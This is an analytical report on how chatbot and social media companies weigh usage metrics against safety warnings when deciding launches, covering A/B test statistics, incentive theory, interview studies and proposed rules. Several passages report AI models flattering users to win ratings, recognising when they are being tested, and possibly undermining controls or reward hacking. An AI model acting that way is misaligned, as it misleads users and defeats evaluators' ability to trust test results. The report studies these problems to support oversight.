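Here *n* is the number of users in each group, *p* is the average of the two proportions and *d* is the difference between them. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users normally return the next day, and the team wants to detect a fall to 49%. Then *p* is 0.495 and *d* is 0.01, so the test needs about 39,000 users in each group, which a popular chatbot easily has.

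Now suppose the team wants to know whether a new version makes a rare harm more common. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is a realistic starting rate. For a 10% relative rise, from 0.07% to 0.077%, *p* is 0.000735 and *d* is only 0.00007. To detect that rise, the test needs about 2.35 million users in each group, 60 times as many as before.

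The gap is wider still if both changes are the same relative size, as the first and third rows here show:

| Change to detect | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Next-day return falls from 50% to 45% | 1,600 |
| Next-day return falls from 50% to 49% | 39,000 |
| Signs of psychosis or mania rise from 0.07% to 0.077% | 2.35 million |
| Signs of psychosis or mania double, to 0.14% | 34,000 |

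A group of 39,000 users would include only about 27 people with signs of psychosis or mania. A 10% rise would add about three more, but chance alone often moves a count that small by five or more. A test large enough to detect a one-point drop in the share of users who return could also detect a doubling of the harm, but it would probably miss a much smaller increase.

*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) gives a shorter rule of thumb, 16 times the variance divided by the square of the effect. For a rare outcome, this becomes

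*n* ≈ 16 ÷ (*r*² × *q*)

where *r* is the relative change and *q* is the share of people affected. If a harm is half as common, the test needs twice as many users. If the team wants to detect a change half as large, it needs four times as many.

Real tests can need more data than these formulas give. A metric that counts sessions may include several from the same person, and those tend to be similar. Zhou and colleagues at Apple found that a test planned for one week needed four once they accounted for this similarity.

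A very large company could still run the test, since two groups of 2.35 million make up about 0.6% of the 800 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in October 2025. But companies don't usually test on that scale. *SQR* (2018) reports that 60% of experiments at LinkedIn affected less than 10% of active users, and that the company's tests often had too few users even though it had millions of visitors a day. An ordinary test would therefore miss a 10% rise in a rare harm. A company of OpenAI's size should still look for one, because at ChatGPT's scale such a rise would mean about 56,000 more people a week.

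### What the 0.07% estimate measures

The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms. As OpenAI points out, emotional distress and mental illness exist in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are unwell. A person in a manic episode may open a chatbot because nobody else is awake at three in the morning. The share could also rise simply because more people with such conditions started using ChatGPT. To find out whether a particular version causes or worsens symptoms, the company would have to compare randomly assigned groups, and that test takes millions of users.

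OpenAI called the figure an initial analysis and warned that it might change materially as its methods improved. The signs appeared in about 0.01% of messages. Finding them requires a classifier, and because they are so rare, many of its flags are wrong. OpenAI compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

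Such mistakes make an A/B test harder to interpret. As an invented example, suppose a classifier recognizes 80% of people who show signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 560 of the 700 real cases and wrongly flag about 1,000 other people. If real cases rose by 10%, total flags would rise by less than 4%. To detect that rise, the test would need about 8 million users in each group instead of 2.35 million. OpenAI's post doesn't give its system's error rates.

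A company sometimes has to decide what to do about a harm before it has an adequate test or classifier for it. OpenAI was in this position with emotional reliance in August 2025, as was Facebook with political posts in countries at risk of violence. But a company can count return visits without judging what a conversation means.

### Harms that come late or fall on other people

A two-week test can miss a harm that takes two months to appear. A delusion may build up over many conversations, and a teenager who compares themselves unfavorably with others on Instagram may not seek help for a year. The company may have launched the product long before anyone notices the harm. Some losses of users are also slow to appear, as with Google's ads, but the team can see a fall in next-day return on the second day.

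Averages also hide harms that fall on few people. In a return rate, someone who stops using a chatbot because they are in the hospital counts the same as someone who got bored. If the person in the hospital had used it obsessively until then, they would have raised the average for weeks.

Other harms fall on people outside the test. When a chatbot convinces a user that they were right in a quarrel, the other person never gets an apology, and that person may not use the chatbot. A false rumor on Facebook may hurt someone who has no account. Harm can also spread from one test group to the other. If the users who get a new ranking system share angrier posts, their friends in the control group will see some of those posts. Both groups then get angrier, and the difference between them understates the effect.

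After such a test, a manager may see a clear fall in return visits and "no significant change" in harm. The second result does not mean that harm stayed the same, because the test may have been too small to detect a change. The Instagram employee's complaint that private accounts brought no detectable benefit is hard to interpret without knowing how large a benefit the test could have detected. The same caution applies when a safety team runs a small test of its own fix and finds no significant fall in engagement.

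Even with perfect measurement, a company would have to judge how much use to give up for how much safety. Suppose a fix would spare 56,000 people a week from an episode of mania but make ChatGPT lose 1% of its weekly users, or 8 million people. That is about 143 lost users for each person spared. All 8 million are a loss to OpenAI, but many of them would lose much less themselves because they could use another chatbot, though some might choose one that flatters them more. A company that looks only at its own numbers will therefore overstate how much the fix hurts its users, and it may also overlook harm that continues elsewhere.

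### Rewards for what is easy to measure

Economists have studied a similar problem in how employers pay people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the narrow skills on the tests. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher was caught giving students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

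In the model, a worker divides time between two tasks. The employer can measure the results of one but not the other, and pays

wage = fixed amount + *a* × measured result

where *a* sets the strength of the reward. An hour on either task is equally tiring. The worker is content to do a certain amount of work without extra pay, and will divide that time as the employer wishes, having nothing to gain by doing otherwise.

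Now suppose the employer makes *a* greater than zero. Only hours spent on the measured task raise the worker's pay, so the worker may put in longer hours but will spend all of them on that task. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer should pay a fixed wage, even to a worker who doesn't mind risk.

In an invented example, the value of a worker's output is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on another. On a fixed wage, the worker spends five hours on each, for a value of 25. Because of a bonus for the measured task, the same worker then stays for 12 hours and spends them all on that task, so the value is 12 × 0 = 0.

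This is an extreme case. The model's general result is that the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the rewards should be for other parts that compete with it for time. This can explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on schedule, even though delays are common and miserable. A builder with such a bonus might rush the details that the homeowner can't easily check.

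A product team at a chatbot company also has two tasks, getting more people to come back and looking for people the product harms. If promotions depend on the first, the model predicts that the second will suffer, even if everyone on the team cares about it. Pay at YouTube and performance reviews at Facebook created such incentives.

The conflict in these cases can be worse than in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where tasks compete only for the worker's time. A careful builder finishes later but doesn't damage the house. A safety fix can also lower the team's metric directly. The engineer who works on it then gets blamed for the drop, in addition to losing time that could have gone toward raising the metric.

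Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with stronger rewards for the first. Social media companies do something like this when they separate growth and integrity teams. But an integrity team's fix changes the same feed the growth team is trying to improve. Dividing the work can protect the integrity team's time without making its fixes more likely to launch. At Facebook, the integrity team often had to show that a fix would not hurt growth.

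The model assumes that the employer values the unmeasured task. It can therefore explain how a company might neglect a harm that its leaders want to prevent, but it can't show that the leaders of Facebook or OpenAI wanted to prevent it. If an executive cares only about the number of daily users, strongly rewarding employees for increasing it serves the executive's goal, even if they neglect the harm as a result.

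### What ethics and safety staff report

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on ethics at technology companies. Several described "North Star" metrics, the main numbers that a company wants its teams to raise. One of them, called Dave in the paper, said quarterly goals would get in the way no matter how much people wanted to do a good job. He had been advised early on that getting the chief executive to adopt an ethics measure as a North Star metric "would have just changed everything".

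Another interviewee, called James, had interned at a large company whose business depended on engagement. His job was to find evidence that would persuade managers to add friction to a product, meaning small obstacles that slow people down. The evidence had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by acting, and James saw none that strong while he was there. To meet that standard, staff must detect a harm, trace it to the product and predict what it will cost the company. Detecting the harm may itself require data from millions of users.

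Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, found much the same thing in interviews with 26 people from 19 organizations. Staff on product teams often had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which users leave), even when those measures didn't fit the work. Because development schedules were short, people favored goals they could measure quickly. Some tried to argue that it was cheaper to fix a problem before launch than after it. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out about the problem. Bad publicity was the most common reason for a company to act.

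Better measurement did not necessarily help. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people at eight companies in 2023, half of them from social media companies. One team managed to build a fairness metric into its company's A/B testing platform, where engineers would see it beside the business metrics. "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another," a participant said. Elsewhere, an applied scientist who joined a major project to reduce its harms was told that the product would ship in three months and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

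The statistics make it hard for safety staff to prove their value even when they succeed, because nobody can identify the people who would have been harmed without a fix. One participant in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues contrasted this with a product team, which can promise a 20% contribution to the company's main metric by the end of a quarter.

Many staff have little formal authority and rely on persuasion and personal contacts, which frequent reorganizations disrupt. James had three bosses during his three-month internship and couldn't learn what earlier teams had already tried. Ali and colleagues also asked product managers they knew at large technology firms about their companies' ethics teams. Only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team. Six acquaintances are a tiny sample, but their replies suggest that a flag could easily fail to reach the person who decides.

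Flagging a harm can also be risky for the person who does it. Dave had started the ethics work at one company but left because he expected to discover problems just before or after a launch and become a whistleblower with "no protections in place". Others said women and people of color faced more pressure, since they might feel a stronger duty to speak up and get a more hostile response. In Rakova and colleagues' sample, 11 of the 26 people did ethics work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and some of these volunteers didn't know how to present it in a performance review. Several people in the sample had left their organizations within about a year, though the study doesn't give their reasons.

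Ethics and safety jobs have not been secure, either. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) notes that during the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, several companies dissolved or sharply cut their AI ethics teams and their trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse, fraud and harmful content. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants lost their jobs before or after their interviews, and one said the teams' work could be "wiped out overnight".

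Formal policies don't always remove the risk of reporting a safety concern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one AI company's policy for employees who want to report such concerns and found that it guaranteed neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts that current and former employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2024 calling for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

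### How general these accounts are

People frustrated with their employers may be more willing to give interviews. Rakova and colleagues and Ali and colleagues found some participants through referrals, which tends to bring in people who know and agree with one another. But the interviews could also miss some of the most serious complaints, because the people who have them may be the least able to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

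A much larger review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion after examining 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave responsible AI work (efforts to make systems fair, safe and accountable) a lower priority than other development. Leaders tended to push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Understaffing led to burnout, and startups had even more trouble finding time and money than large companies.

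The review includes Rakova and colleagues' study among its 161, so it does not independently confirm the earlier interviews. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. About 80% included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Much of the research is about fairness between demographic groups, so it is better evidence about the position of ethics staff in general than about sycophancy or teenagers' privacy. None of these interview studies shows how many harmful launches a company would have avoided by giving its staff more authority.

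Deng and colleagues also found progress, with companies increasingly adopting mandatory checklists, internal audits and oversight committees, and more of the staff now holding official roles. At some of the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, a product team had to document possible harms before a release, and reviewers could require essential changes first. Those procedures gave ethics staff more power in negotiations, but the scientist with three months to "do your best" worked at a company that had such procedures.

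### The case for trusting usage data

Safety staff can be wrong, and a company that always deferred to them would make bad products. Most product ideas at Microsoft failed when tested, and there is no obvious reason to expect safety staff to be much better at predicting how users will react. A fix that sounds sensible may annoy people and protect nobody. An A/B test can show this in a few days, and the result doesn't depend on who proposed the fix or how forcefully they argued for it.

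Safety staff also vary in expertise. Trust and safety teams are "most often born in a crisis", according to research that *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) cites, and their founding members sometimes lack relevant experience. Trained experts also disagree about what a good response looks like. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge ChatGPT's responses to people in serious distress, two clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A product tester's sense that a chatbot is too friendly deserves at least as much doubt as those clinical judgments.

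Safety staff may also have skewed incentives, because a harmful feature they let through may be reported in the news, while they will rarely hear from the people who would have enjoyed a harmless feature they blocked. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applies here as well. If a company strongly rewarded its safety team only for reducing a measured harm, it would encourage the team to neglect whether the product was still useful.

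Another argument is that overriding users' preferences is paternalistic. Adults can decide for themselves how much encouragement they want from a chatbot or how much political argument they want in a feed. The staff who object may have different tastes from the public, and usage data from millions of people is less likely than their judgment to reflect the tastes of a small group in California. This argument is weaker for teenagers and for people who believe a sycophantic chatbot is objective.

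Many ethics staff accept some version of this view. Ahlawat and colleagues found that a number of participants saw their job as providing accurate information and thought others were better placed to make the final decision. The scientist who had been told that their findings didn't matter was frustrated when product teams gave up ethics for speed, but still thought it was right for product managers to decide, because it was "similarly important to have the model actually provide benefits to users".

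Usage data can even help safety staff persuade product teams. Dave often met teams who feared that his suggestions would make their models less accurate, but he hadn't seen that happen. Teams that test a fix may find that it reduces usage only slightly, as Instagram did when it sent fewer notifications.

The value of data on return visits depends on what the staff are claiming. If a tester predicts that a new version will irritate users, and more of them come back, the tester was probably wrong. But if the tester claims that the chatbot flatters people, a rise in return visits proves very little, because flattery and real improvement can both bring people back.

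Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of testers' flags about flattery are right, and that return visits rise in 70% of cases when the flag is right and 60% when it is wrong. Out of 100 flagged versions, return visits would rise for 28 that flatter people and 36 that don't. Of those 64 versions, about 44% would be flattering, compared with 40% of all flagged versions, so a rise in return visits should make a manager slightly more worried about the flag.

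OpenAI was in roughly this position with HH in April 2025. The A/B test was useful evidence about whether people would enjoy HH, but not about whether they enjoyed it for a good reason.

How much weight a flag deserves also depends on how often such flags turn out to be right. Microsoft could report the success rate of its product ideas because it had tested them and kept the results. No company appears to have published a similar record for its safety staff's warnings, so managers who overrule those warnings and the critics of those managers are both relying on a few memorable cases.

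## Rules a company can set for itself

A company can decide in advance what it will do when a launch metric and a staff warning conflict. It can block any launch that fails a test, limit the harm it will accept, or give that harm a fixed weight against the metric's gains. It can also wait for slower evidence, give the decision to someone outside the product team, or let users choose between versions. Of these rules, a sycophancy test with a pass mark would have been the most likely to stop OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI now tests its models for emotional reliance and for unsafe answers about self-harm, but in August 2026 it released a model that had done significantly worse than its predecessor on a self-harm test.

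### Tests that can stop a launch

A company can require staff to test a new model on a fixed set of prompts and cancel the launch if its answers score below a pass mark. After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over bad behavior, even when the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's impression.

Rare harms are hard to detect in A/B tests, but staff writing a behavior test can choose prompts that provoke the behavior. In the invented example of three changes to GPT-4o's training, each change alone raised the share of flattering answers from 3% to 7%. A test with about 470 prompts per model would detect that rise four times out of five, according to the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

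However, the test covers only behaviors somebody has thought of. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, it had a test for sycophancy but not yet one for emotional reliance. Testers' impressions can fill such gaps, which is why OpenAI's promise to act on them matters. But few models would ship if any tester's unease could stop a launch, so a manager still has to decide whose concerns are enough to stop one. OpenAI described its choice in April as whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and another manager could easily frame the decision the same way.

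The pass mark can also cause problems. If a new model only has to do as well as the current one, the flattery already in the product can stay indefinitely. If the company sets an absolute standard, the current model may fail it as well, and managers will be tempted to lower the standard.

A good score can also mislead. Engineers may train a model on prompts much like the ones in the test, and some models can recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognizing tests than the model before it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The finding wasn't specific to sycophancy tests, but a model that recognizes such a test might be more candid in it than with users.

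### Limits on harm in the A/B test

A company could also make a measure of harm a guardrail metric in its A/B tests, as Meta did when it limited how much a ranking change could worsen safety. How the company handles tests too small to give a clear answer is important. Such tests will nearly always pass if the company blocks a launch only when the test shows that harm rose by more than the limit, and nearly always fail if it requires the test to show that harm stayed within the limit.

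Suppose the harm is signs of psychosis or mania, which affect 0.07% of users, and the limit is a 10% relative rise. Under the stricter version, even a change that did no harm would need about two million users in each group to have a good chance of passing. A company could launch very little if it applied the stricter version to every small adjustment, so it would probably reserve it for changes that staff had flagged.

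Small permitted increases can also add up. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly its first year. If each of five updates raised a harm by 10%, the total rise would be 61% (1.1⁵ − 1), even though every launch stayed within the limit. To prevent this, the company could compare each new version with a fixed older one instead of the version it replaces.

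Limits can also protect safety fixes. When Zuckerberg said in 2020 that Facebook would not launch a fix with a "material tradeoff" in MSI, nobody recorded how large a loss was material. If he had named a figure, such as 0.5%, the integrity team could have designed a fix to meet it, and executives would have found it harder to change the standard after seeing the result. But executives who care mainly about growth could set the figure at zero.

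### A price for harm

A fixed limit on harm is the same whether a change attracts a thousand users or ten million. A company can instead set an exchange rate, which is the number of additional users that would justify harm to one more person.

Suppose a change to ChatGPT would add 1%, or 8 million people, to its 800 million weekly users, but would also add 10%, or 56,000 people, to the 560,000 who show signs of psychosis or mania. Both increases are invented. By launching the change, OpenAI would accept harm to one more person for about every 143 users gained. A company that required at least 1,000 new users for each additional person harmed would reject the change, while one that required only 100 would launch it.

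Stating the rate can expose inconsistent decisions that a company might otherwise never notice. Suppose one team refuses a fix that would lose the company 50 users for each person spared harm, while another refuses a launch that would gain 1,000 users for each person harmed. The company is treating the same harm as worth less than 50 users in one case and more than 1,000 in the other.

The calculation also shows how much depends on a number that the company seldom knows:

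| Rise in the harm | Additional people harmed | Users gained per person harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11,200 | 714 |
| 10% | 56,000 | 143 |
| 25% | 140,000 | 57 |

A company that required 100 users per person would launch the change in the first two cases and reject it in the third. An ordinary A/B test may be too small to distinguish the three cases.

Unless the company gives harms different weights, the rate counts someone who has a frightening weekend and someone who dies as one person harmed each. It also counts a new user as a gain even if that person has only switched from a similar chatbot and is no better off. Most of the people harmed are not the people who gain, and some may be teenagers or relatives who never used the product. At any fixed rate, enough new users would justify any number of people harmed, so a company that uses such a rate also needs an upper limit on harm.

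None of the companies in these disputes has published an exchange rate between growth and safety, but some had the figures to calculate one. Instagram's growth team forecast that private accounts would reduce the number of monthly active teenagers by 1.5 million a year, and Meta estimated that private accounts would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day. That is 3.6 fewer unwanted interactions a day for each teenager lost in the first year. The result is rough because the two estimates may not cover the same accounts, but it is a clearer description of the choice than an employee's remark that "the growth impact was too high".

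### Longer tests and different targets

A company can also delay its final decision on a change, keep some users on the old version, and compare the two groups after several months. Google's experiments with ads and Facebook's with notifications show that waiting can reverse the initial conclusion. This works if users eventually notice that the product is serving them badly. But in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people did not tire of a sycophantic chatbot, so a longer test of flattery might only confirm that users like it.

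Chatbots also change quickly. OpenAI updated GPT-4o so often that it would have replaced the version being tested before a six-month holdout ended. And if the new version is the one in doubt, a longer test exposes its users to the suspected harm for longer. At a company with 500 million users, a test on 1% of them would expose five million people.

Changing the target metric can be faster. YouTube replaced views with watch time and later gave more weight to time viewers said they valued. A chatbot company could ask people a week after a conversation whether the advice had turned out well. This would identify some people whom a thumbs-up rating misses, such as those who regretted sending messages Claude had written for them. It would still miss people who continue to believe the chatbot was right to take their side in a quarrel.

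### A decision-maker outside the product team

OpenAI already divides some safety decisions among several groups. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks from advanced models, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI later called the original framework, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

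A company could use a similar procedure for flagged behavior. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on usage would hear from the product team and the staff who raised the flag, then write down the decision and the reasons for it. The record would include what staff flagged, which metric moved and by how much, and what later evidence would show that the decision was wrong. After a few dozen decisions, the company could calculate how often the warnings had been right, a figure managers currently lack.

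Review from outside the product team can fail to make a product safer. At Facebook, policy, legal and public relations staff reviewed integrity changes, and their reviews created more chances to stop a safety fix. At Instagram, five teams outside the growth team wanted to launch private accounts in August 2020, but they had no authority to enforce their advice, and Meta did not launch the accounts that year.

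Written reasons can also be insincere. Instagram staff were asked for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made", and a company may get the same kind of story if it requires an explanation only after the decision. An explanation is more useful if the decision-maker has to write it before the launch and staff who disagree can add their objections to the same document.

### Letting users choose

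A company can also let each user decide, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT's personality menu. This works well when people differ only in taste. It helps much less when staff have flagged a behavior as harmful, because the company still has to choose the default, which most people will probably keep. And a personality menu mainly changes tone, while experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that agreement does more than friendliness to raise a chatbot's ratings. If the menu offers a very agreeable version, the people who choose it may be the ones it harms most. OpenAI faced this problem when it restored GPT-4o for subscribers who were strongly attached to it.

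### The April 2025 decision under each rule

The rules would have led to different decisions about HH, OpenAI's April 2025 update:

| Rule | What OpenAI would have needed | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Launch-blocking test | A sycophancy test with a pass mark | No launch |
| Limit on harm in the A/B test | A measure of sycophancy in users' conversations | No launch, if the measure was any good |
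| Exchange rate | An estimate of the harm | Unclear |
| Longer test | Several months | A delay, then possibly a launch |
| Outside decision-maker | Authority to overrule the product team | Unclear |
| Choice of personality | A menu and a second model | Launch as an option |

The sycophancy test is the strongest candidate because HH's flattery was so obvious that users were mocking it within two days. Even a crude test would probably have caught it. But the same test might not have led OpenAI to remove GG, the March version it restored. If HH only had to be no more sycophantic than GG to pass, OpenAI would have blocked HH and kept GG, which Altman also thought flattered people too much.

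OpenAI admitted that its A/B tests lacked the right signals for sycophancy, so it would have needed new measurements to apply a limit on harm. HH would easily have passed a test based only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and return visits.

An exchange rate between new users and people harmed would have required an estimate that no practical test could provide. Suppose HH had brought in 1% more users, about 5 million at the time, and OpenAI had required 1,000 new users for each person harmed. The rule would then have allowed HH to harm at most 5,000 people. If 0.07% of 500 million users already had signs of psychosis or mania, the limit would have been a rise from 350,000 people to 355,000, or 1.4%. An A/B test would need about 112 million users in each group to detect a rise that small. OpenAI would have had to guess the harm, and the people who wanted to launch HH would probably have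 underestimated it.

An outside decision-maker might have made the same mistake as OpenAI's managers if the formal complaint was only about tone. But if the file had also included the Slack discussion of sycophancy, the launch would have been much harder to defend in writing. A written decision would at least have recorded who approved the launch, which OpenAI has never disclosed.

### What can stop a launch now

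OpenAI has made its tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm more demanding since October 2025. A simulated user now holds a long conversation with the model and adapts to its replies. OpenAI checks every reply against its policies, not just the last one as in its standard tests.

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for a ChatGPT update on August 6, the company compared two new models with the latest version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which they were replacing. These are the shares of replies that broke its policies:

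| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 1.1% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Self-harm | 3.3% | 9.9% | 8.9% |

OpenAI reported that Sol's decline on self-harm was statistically significant and that its other two results were largely comparable with the old model's. It released the models anyway, saying that its online experiments had not shown an increase in undesirable responses on any of the three subjects. It promised to keep monitoring them and to investigate why the simulations and the online results differed.

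This was a better reason than OpenAI had in April 2025, because the online experiments tested for harmful answers as well as user satisfaction. Sol's other results also supported the decision. Its score on a separate set of difficult self-harm conversations had barely changed, and it still did better in the self-harm simulation than the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant. The simulations are deliberately extreme, so the 9.9% figure is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

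OpenAI did not report how many people took part in the online experiments, so outsiders can't tell how large an increase the experiments could have missed. It also released the models before explaining the disagreement, so the self-harm simulation was not enough by itself to block the launch in August 2026. OpenAI did not name a score that would have stopped the release.

Sycophancy has become less prominent in OpenAI's safety reports. In the August 2025 report for GPT-5, OpenAI listed minimizing it among the model's significant advances. The contents page of the August 2026 report has no entry for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, doesn't mention it in any heading in the chapters on safety, health and alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). The seven main points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same launch include neither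 sycophancy nor emotional reliance. OpenAI may still run its sycophancy tests without publishing the scores, or report them under another name, but then outsiders can't check whether a bad score would stop a launch.

OpenAI still reports on emotional reliance. It reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three simulations, and wrote that its models should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. However, it used the word "blocking" for alignment tests run before employees can use a model, and the alignment tests it described mostly check whether a model respects restrictions and reports honestly on its work.

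OpenAI's broader policies have a similar emphasis. Its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation is the closest of these to sycophancy, but it may not include a chatbot that flatters people because users rewarded flattery. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes blocking safeguards and monitoring, and its section on released models is about misuse and misalignment.

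Anthropic has had a sycophancy test since 2022, but it is unclear whether a poor result could stop a launch there. The same is true of Google.

### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began letting outside researchers work inside the companies as embedded assessors. These researchers could in principle see when managers had overruled a flag from safety staff. Their published assignments are on other topics, although one could come close to the subject of sycophancy.

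Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have employee-like access so that they could assess the risks of building Anthropic's models and publish their conclusions. The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

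OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. One of the four, the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes its assignment in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. That is a serious question, but a model can flatter millions of people without trying to undermine its alignment or controls.

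Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has the assignment closest to sycophancy. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The announcement doesn't mention sycophancy or emotional reliance, but learning to flatter people for thumbs-up ratings could reasonably count as reward hacking. Transluce may also run some of its own tests on the models.

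Transluce's access includes a few models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests, old transcripts and safety documents. The list doesn't include A/B test results, which Transluce would need to find out whether a satisfaction metric had outweighed a safety flag. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will tell the public what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

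Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but wrote that the program did not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, after the pilot.

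The terms give Transluce some independence. It takes no payment from OpenAI, controls its own report, and can bring disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. However, OpenAI can ask for non-public information to be removed from the published version, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction would presumably cover a model awaiting launch, so if Transluce found such a model sycophantic, it could warn the committee before the launch but not the public.

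## Rules imposed from outside the company

Laws and lawsuits mostly address a product's effects on people and leave companies to decide how to weigh staff warnings against launch metrics. In December 2025, American state attorneys general asked AI companies to change how they make that decision, but their letter has no legal force. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) legally requires the largest platforms to assess certain risks before launching some features. Plaintiffs in the lawsuits over GPT-4o can demand internal records, which could expose OpenAI's past decisions.

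| Measure | What it means for the decision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general's letter | Separate revenue from safety decisions and name responsible executives | Sent December 2025, not binding |
| California's SB 243 | No rule on launch metrics | In force since January 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Companies must explain how they test for harm | Opened September 2025 |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Assess risks before major changes and reduce them | Binding on the largest platforms since 2023 |
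| Coordinated suits against OpenAI | Possible disclosure of internal records | 33 cases by December 2026 |

### The attorneys general's letter

In 2025, 42 attorneys general, most from US states and a few from US territories, sent a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Luka. They cited OpenAI's postmortem as evidence that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make a chatbot more sycophantic than its developer intended. They listed 16 changes and asked the companies to commit to them by January 16, 2026.

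Two of the changes concern how companies make decisions. One reads, in full, "Separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety." The other is to name the executives responsible for sycophantic outputs and for product releases, and to tie staff and leaders' performance metrics to safety "instead of just user growth or revenue".

The request about revenue is too brief to settle much. OpenAI launched HH because users preferred it and came back more often, and neither measure is revenue. A company could keep its finance staff out of every safety review, as the attorneys general seem to want, and still make the same decision. The request about executives is more useful because it mentions user growth. It would also establish who approved the launch, a question OpenAI has left open since April 2025. But if bonuses depend on a measure of safety, staff have a reason to improve the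 measure by defining harm narrowly.

The first public replies were vague. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, OpenAI said it shared the officials' concerns and was reviewing the letter, and Perplexity said it led the industry in making AI more accurate. Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment. Neither OpenAI nor Perplexity committed to separating revenue from safety or to naming an executive. The coalition also asked for meetings, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), so the companies may have said more in private.

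The letter isn't legally binding, but its signers can sue, and they warned that the companies might already be breaking state law. After New York subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, the company promised to respond "constructively" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). Eight states sued OpenAI that October, including five whose attorneys general had signed the letter.

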